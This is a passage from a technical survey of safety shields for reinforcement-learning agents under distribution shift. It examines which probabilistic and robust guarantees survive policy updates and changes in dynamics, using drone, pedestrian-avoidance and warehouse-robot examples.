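In simulation, a drone with an unknown payload had to pass five pairs of obstacles, and the wind suddenly reversed during the flight. The filter succeeded from all 26 starting points. A filter with a fixed worst-case model was also safe every time but never reached the goal, because the drone climbed out of the arena. Three adaptive filters succeeded in 62% to 88% of runs. Their collisions all happened after no command passed the test near an obstacle and the drone fell back on its unfiltered command.

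Keeping more models made the drone modestly more cautious. In a further test, its median closest distance to an obstacle was 16.7 cm with only the best model and 26.7 cm with the largest tolerance. But the best model alone had also succeeded from all 26 starting points, and all the hardware tests used it alone, so the experiments don't show how many accidents joint permission prevents.

A shield that checks each possible model separately can approve an unsafe action. Suppose a robot's steering motor may have lost half its strength. To get through a narrow turn, a healthy motor needs a gentle command and a weak one needs a strong command. Entering the turn passes both checks because there is a safe way through under each model, but once the robot is in the turn, no command is safe under both. A joint shield has to check future commands against both models together and keep the robot from entering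 the turn, unless the robot can test its steering first.

Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes*, worked out how hard this joint planning is when one of two known transition laws applies and never changes. An algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a single strategy can avoid all risk under both laws. If some risk is acceptable, as it is for a probabilistic shield, the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. A robust shield avoids this difficulty by letting the worst law vary from step to step. Raskin and Sankur consider that too pessimistic, because it makes no use of what the robot has learned about which law applies.

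Using that knowledge can take a lot of memory. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023) shows that the smallest policy that works for every law on a list may need memory exponential in the length of the list. Like Fulton and Platzer's algorithm, the paper assumes that a law never comes back once it has been ruled out.

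## Which safety claims survive each kind of shift

Every guarantee for a shield covers only certain transition laws, and some cover only certain policies. Most fit one template. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data,

Pr(violation | π, P) ≤ θ for every policy π in Π and every transition law P in U.

Here Π is a set of policies, U is a set of laws and θ is the risk limit. The guarantee still applies after learning changes the policy if the new policy is in Π, and after the environment changes if the new law is in U. The values of δ and θ don't determine either set, so a reader has to find Π and U in the proof's assumptions.

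### One number, two guarantees

If the engineers certify the warehouse robot as a whole instead of lane by lane, the log has 40 slips in 2,010 trips, so the 95% upper bound on the slip rate is 0.050. The upper bound for the main lane alone is also 0.050, but it covers only trips in that lane, while the first bound covers the overall slip rate across all lanes.

The main lane's bound holds under every policy, as long as the lane's slip rate doesn't depend on anything else the policy controls. It also holds when the dynamics change, provided the slip rate stays inside the interval. The oil spill moves the slip rate outside the interval, so the bound is no longer guaranteed.

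The bound for the whole log averages over the old policy's trips. If the robot switches to the shortcut, its slip rate becomes 0.20, four times the bound, even though the floor hasn't changed. The engineers could extend the bound to nearby policies. Raising the shortcut's share of trips by 0.05 would raise the overall slip rate by at most 0.05, even if every extra shortcut trip ended in a slip, so the robot would stay within its limit of 0.10. Janner and colleagues' bound has the same structure, a measured error plus a term for how far the policy has moved.

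Conformal prediction has the same weakness if engineers calibrate it only once. A margin that covers 95% of errors under the old policy can fail on every trip down a lane that policy used on 5% of its trips.

| Guarantee | Policies covered | Laws covered | After a policy update | After an oil spill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust shield, one interval per state-action pair | All that obey the shield | All within the intervals | Holds | Fails if the new slip rate is outside the interval |
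| Average over the log | The old policy | The law during logging | Can fail | Can fail |
| Conformal margin, calibrated once | The policy during calibration | The law during calibration | Can fail | Can fail |
| Fulton and Platzer's list of models | All that obey the shield | The listed models, with no change during an episode | Holds | Can fail if the shield has already ruled out "oily" |
| False-alarm limit of a test on one lane | All | Any constant law the test allows for | Holds | Doesn't apply, since an alarm is now correct |

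Experiments with a shield may not meet the conditions in that shield's row. For example, the first row's guarantee does not cover Brorholt and colleagues' training runs, because the runs used default intervals and the agent ignored the shield on some steps.

### How an average gets into approximate model-based shielding

Intervals for individual pairs are impractical when the state is a video image. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) presents a shield for such settings that uses a neural world model. Before each action, the shield simulates 512 possible futures of 15 steps, with the agent's current policy choosing the later actions. Learned cost estimates extend the look-ahead to 30 steps. If at least 99% of the simulated futures are safe, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, a backup policy trained only to avoid violations chooses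 the action.

The theorem behind this method doesn't mention average error. Let T(s′ | s) be the true probability of moving from s to s′ under the current policy, and let T̂ be the world model's version. To estimate the probability of staying safe for n steps to within ε, the theorem requires

D_TV( T(· | s), T̂(· | s) ) ≤ ε/n in every state s,

where D_TV is the total variation distance. With the experiments' values of ε = 0.09 and n = 30, the model may be wrong by at most 0.003 in any state. The theorem also requires at least (2/ε²) ln(2/δ) simulated futures. For δ = 0.05 that is 911, and with 512 the theorem guarantees an accurate estimate only about 75% of the time.

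The world model learns from a replay buffer filled by earlier policies, so training reduces its average error over the states those policies visited. The error on a rarely visited state-action pair can still be large. If a pair makes up a share d of the data and the average error is e, the error on that pair can be as high as e/d. The robot's model can therefore have an average error of about 0.001 and still be wrong by 0.20 on the shortcut.

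Goodall and Belardinelli train the model to reduce the distance "in the hope that we may use the results", but don't claim to have closed this gap. A year later, their *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) extended the theorem to continuous states and actions. The new version assumes that the Kullback–Leibler divergence is at most ε²/(2n²), again in every state. They call this assumption "quite strong" and note that it may hold only once the agent has explored the whole state space sufficiently, although accuracy in the part that matters for safety may be enough.

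Even with a table of counts instead of a neural network, the guarantee depends on the policy, because T combines the policy with the transition law. The 2023 paper has a theorem for this case. With A actions and K possible next states, the distance in a state is at most α, with probability 1 − δ, if the data contain at least

m = (K²/α²) ln(2AK/δ)

uses of every action that the policy takes with probability α/(AK) or more. Rarer actions are exempt.

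For the robot, A and K are both 2. If α and δ are both 0.10, m is 1,753, and lanes that the policy takes on fewer than 2.5% of trips are exempt. The old policy took the shortcut on 0.5% of trips, so only the main lane counts, and its 2,000 trips are enough. When the robot switches to the shortcut, the theorem requires 1,753 trips there. The log has only ten, so the theorem's condition no longer holds, although the theorem is still true.

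The shield reduced violations. Over 10 million steps of the Atari game KungFuMaster, an agent had 10,936 violations with the shield and 427,476 without it. In Enduro, a racing game, violations fell only from 167,933 to 132,147. Each figure comes from a single run. In the 2024 paper, which used five runs per task, one version of the shielded agent had 9,354 violations in a navigation task, compared with 24,996 for an agent that learned from penalties. The policies changed throughout training, so these results are evidence that the method can help during covariate shift. They don't show whether the model was accurate in every state, and the games' rules never changed.

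### Carrying a conformal guarantee from one policy to the next

A conformal guarantee can survive a policy update if engineers can limit how much the update changes the data. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) does this for a car that has to avoid a pedestrian. The pedestrian reacts to the car, so data collected under one driving plan may not describe how the pedestrian will move under the next. This is a covariate shift because the way the pedestrian reacts to a given car movement stays the same.

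The method starts with a fixed prediction of the pedestrian's path. The car must keep a safe distance from every path within a radius r of that prediction. Each update then has three steps:

1. Recalibrate. The car drives the current plan π_j many times. For each run, the score is the largest distance between the pedestrian's predicted and actual positions. A high quantile of these scores, q_j, is a valid radius for the current plan. With 1,000 runs, a target of 90% and 95% confidence, q_j is the 939th smallest score. Using the 939th instead of the 900th allows for the limited amount of data.
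2. Bound the effect of the update. If no control command changes by more than c, the pedestrian's position changes by at most β_T × c at any time within the horizon T.
3. Inflate the radius. The next plan uses

r_(j+1) = q_j + β_T × ‖π_(j+1) − π_j‖,

where ‖π_(j+1) − π_j‖ is the largest change in any command.

The constant β_T comes from Lipschitz constants, which limit how much an output can change per unit change in an input. Let L_Xx and L_Xu limit the effect of the car's position and command on its own next position. Let L_Yy, L_Yx and L_Yu limit the effects of the pedestrian's position, the car's position and the car's command on the pedestrian's next position. Changes to the commands add up in the car's position, and then again in the pedestrian's:

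A_T = L_Xu (1 + L_Xx + … + L_Xx^(T−1)),

β_T = (L_Yx A_T + L_Yu)(1 + L_Yy + … + L_Yy^(T−1)).

The rule is circular, because the new radius depends on the new plan and the new plan depends on the radius. A computer can search for a radius that satisfies it. There is also a formula if the planner's commands change by at most L_U per unit of radius and κ = β_T L_U is below 1. When q_j is no larger than the old radius,

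r_(j+1) = (q_j + κ r_j) / (1 + κ).

When q_j is larger, the formula is (q_j − κ r_j) / (1 − κ), and the radius grows.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration runs, the next plan is safe with probability at least 1 − α. The proof requires a starting radius already known to be safe, valid Lipschitz constants and a plan that satisfies the constraints. The guarantee covers only one update at a time. With 95% confidence for each update, the chance that 20 successive guarantees all hold could be as low as 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so a long training run needs a much smaller δ.

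The prediction model in the car experiment was deliberately designed to leave out the pedestrian's tendency to move away from the car. The radius settled near 0.78, and the pedestrian stayed inside the predicted region often enough to meet the 90% target. When the car recalibrated without the inflation, this coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the plan had stabilised. Rules that kept their first calibration had a smaller radius, about 0.54, and their coverage also collapsed. A pedestrian can leave the region without being hit, but the guarantee depends on this coverage.

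The second experiment had one quadcopter flying among five others, with κ = 0.6. The radius started at 8 metres and the first quantile was about 1.31 metres, so the formula gave (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 = 3.82 metres. After five updates, the radius was about 1 metre. Coverage stayed above 90%, and the quadcopter earned more reward than under the rules without inflation. However, there were no collisions under any of the rules, because the other quadcopters had learned to keep clear. The experiment supports the claim that the method can shrink an unnecessarily large radius, but it doesn't show that the inflation prevents accidents. The theorem that the radius converges doesn't apply to this run, because it requires κ to be below 1/3.

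The worst-case value of β_T can be too large to use. In the car experiment, if the car and the pedestrian stay at least the required 0.8 apart, the formulas give a β_T of about 190. Changing one speed command by 0.01 would then add 1.9 to the radius. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues let engineers estimate β_T from data instead, but the guarantee then fails if the estimate is too low.

### Why the inflation doesn't cover a new law

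The constant β_T compares two plans under the same law. Suppose a school opens nearby and pedestrians start to behave differently, while the car keeps its old plan. The change in commands is zero, so the inflation is zero, even though the pedestrians' paths have changed.

The same derivation could include a second term. If the new law moves the pedestrian's next position by at most D compared with the old one, the path changes by at most an additional

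D (1 + L_Yy + … + L_Yy^(T−1)).

The engineers would have to assume a value for D, because they can't determine it from data collected before the change. Recalibration would restore the guarantee if the new law stays constant, but in the car experiment that would take 1,000 runs.

An oil spill would be even harder to include because it changes how the robot responds to commands. The method assumes that the robot's own dynamics are known and deterministic, and it leaves no margin for errors in them.

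### When the label doesn't match the experiment

Claims about "distribution shift" are hard to classify because researchers use the phrase for both covariate shift and dynamics change. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) report that their approach is robust to distribution shifts without further training. Dyna-Q is an algorithm that learns from both real experience and experience simulated with a model. The tests used two small grid worlds in which the agent's state was its own position. In one, new obstacles blocked the route the agent had learned. In the other, a gate that was open during training stayed closed until the third time step. In both worlds, a move that used to succeed now led to a collision, so the transition law had changed.

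Jin and colleagues' shield checks whether the agent's intended path is safe for the next few steps. If it isn't, the shield simulates safe alternatives and temporarily revises the agent's estimates of which actions are best. In the test with new obstacles, an agent without a shield crashed. A simpler shield, which replaced unsafe moves with a stop, kept the agent safe but left it stuck. Jin and colleagues' shield, looking one step ahead, found routes that averaged 6% longer than the best possible. In the test with a gate, its routes were also 6% longer than the best, compared with 35% for an agent retrained in the new world. The simpler shield did best in that test because it waited at the gate, which soon opened.

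These results concern finding good routes after a dynamics change. The shield was given a safety controller and correct information about which moves were safe in the changed environment, so the agent's safety followed from what the shield was given. The experiments don't show that a shield with a learned safety model would have kept the agent safe.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) gives a different arrangement of obstacles and a longer time horizon as examples of a changed environment, but its experiment tests only the longer horizon. A policy trained on 200-step runs had to move a cart to the right while balancing a pole for 1,000 steps. The physics stayed the same, but the longer runs took the cart and pole into unfamiliar states, which is a covariate shift.

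Before each action, Bastani's shield simulates the next state and checks whether a backup policy could still bring the system to a safe resting state from there. If not, the backup policy takes over. In 100 random runs of 1,000 steps, the unshielded policy visited almost no safe states, while the shielded policy visited only safe ones. This is good evidence that a shield with an accurate model can protect an agent whose policy fails in unfamiliar states. The result provides no evidence about new obstacles or different physics, because the shield used the known dynamics throughout.

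Whether a shift counts as covariate shift or dynamics change also depends on what the state includes, as with the robot's missing oil sensor. Bastani suggests including the obstacles in the state, which would make a new layout a new state under the same dynamics, whereas a new wall changes the dynamics for the grid-world agent. Anyone claiming robustness therefore has to specify what the state contains.

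### Naming the component that changed

Wibowo and colleagues propose a stricter vocabulary, dividing each step of interaction into five components that can change separately: where the agent starts, how it observes the state, how its policy is implemented, how the environment responds and how it assigns rewards. A claim of robustness should name the components tested, the changes made to them, and whether those changes occurred between training and deployment, during continued interaction, or both. Success under one combination is not evidence of success under the others.

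To test this, Wibowo and colleagues trained three standard algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO) in a 30-by-30 grid world. After 250 episodes they changed one component and continued training for another 150. The table gives the results for DQN, averaged over five runs. The first 250 episodes were the same in every condition, so all of the difference from the unchanged world arose in the last 150. The last column gives the approximate loss in success rate over those episodes.

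| Component | Change | Success rate over all 400 episodes | Loss after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.687 | None |
| Policy implementation | Action scores rounded | 0.639 | 0.13 |
| Transition law | Obstacles start to move | 0.616 | 0.19 |
| Rewards | Different rewards and penalties | 0.594 | 0.25 |
| Starting state | Agent starts on another side | 0.522 | 0.44 |
| Observation | View shifted by one cell | 0.479 | 0.55 |

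Which change does the most harm depends on the algorithm. DQN recovered best from the moving obstacles, but the same change harmed PPO the most. The shifted view caused sharp drops for DQN and A2C but only a small decline for PPO. The experiment used one environment and one change per component, so it can't show which components are most dangerous in general, and it measured success instead of safety. It does show that robustness to one kind of change doesn't necessarily carry over to others.

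Naming the component that shifted doesn't always make a safety claim specific enough. Wibowo and colleagues also reanalysed published results from a driving simulator in which the starting state includes both the weather and the road layout. The SVEA method did about 8% better in mildly altered weather than in training, but lost about 96% of its return on new road layouts. Calling SVEA robust to "changes in the starting state" would therefore have been misleading.

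Ordinary policy updates don't count as shifts in this taxonomy, because learning changes the policy's parameters without changing how the policy is implemented. Wibowo and colleagues explicitly exclude the coverage gap between a fixed dataset and a newly learned policy. This keeps the term precise, but it means the robot's move to the shortcut is not a shift. An engineer could test all five components with a fixed policy and never discover that the model of the shortcut was wrong. For a shield, the list needs a sixth entry for the policies the guarantee covers.

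A guarantee that covers every policy makes some of the other entries easier to settle. A change in rewards can make the robot slip more often only by changing which actions it chooses, so a robust shield already allows for it. The shield also allows for a change in how the policy is implemented, provided it checks the command the motors receive. The guarantee does not cover a faulty sensor, because if the robot mistakes the shortcut for the main lane, the shield applies the wrong interval.

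### A safety claim for the warehouse robot

For the robot, a complete claim could be "With at least 90% confidence, the probability of a slip is at most 0.10 on every trip," followed by the conditions.

| Part of the claim | Condition |
|---|---|
| Law | The main lane's slip rate is still within the interval calculated from the log, whose upper end is 0.073. |
| Policies | The robot may follow any policy, and may keep learning, if it obeys the shield on every trip and keeps its old timetable. |
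| Data | The log contains 2,000 trips on the main lane with 40 slips, and ten on the shortcut with none. The robot correctly recorded the lane and the outcome of each trip. |
| Detector | A CUSUM test checks every trip on the main lane, and the robot stops when the alarm goes off. |

The upper bound is 0.073 instead of 0.050 so that it holds even if the old policy chose its lanes in response to earlier slips. The confidence is 90% because each lane's interval has a 5% chance of being wrong. The timetable matters because the floor might be wetter at some hours than others. The shield blocks the shortcut, so the claim doesn't depend on whether that lane is dangerous.

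The detector's limit on false alarms should hold for every slip rate the safety claim allows. The earlier CUSUM compared slip rates of 0.02 and 0.20, and its limit assumes that the original rate was exactly 0.02. If the true rate were 0.05, which the claim allows, false alarms could be more frequent than that limit. If the CUSUM instead compares 0.073 with 0.20 and keeps the same threshold, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 visits for every slip rate up to 0.073. However, it responds more slowly. If oil raises the rate to 0.20, the alarm takes about 83 visits and 17 slips, compared with 23 visits and five slips for the earlier CUSUM.

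A smaller rise, such as to 0.12, would put the robot over its limit without reliably setting off this alarm. A second CUSUM, comparing 0.073 with 0.12, would take about 500 visits and 60 slips to detect that change. Running both lowers the guaranteed average time to a false alarm to 500 visits. The claim should include these delays, because the limit of 0.10 doesn't hold between a spill and the alarm.
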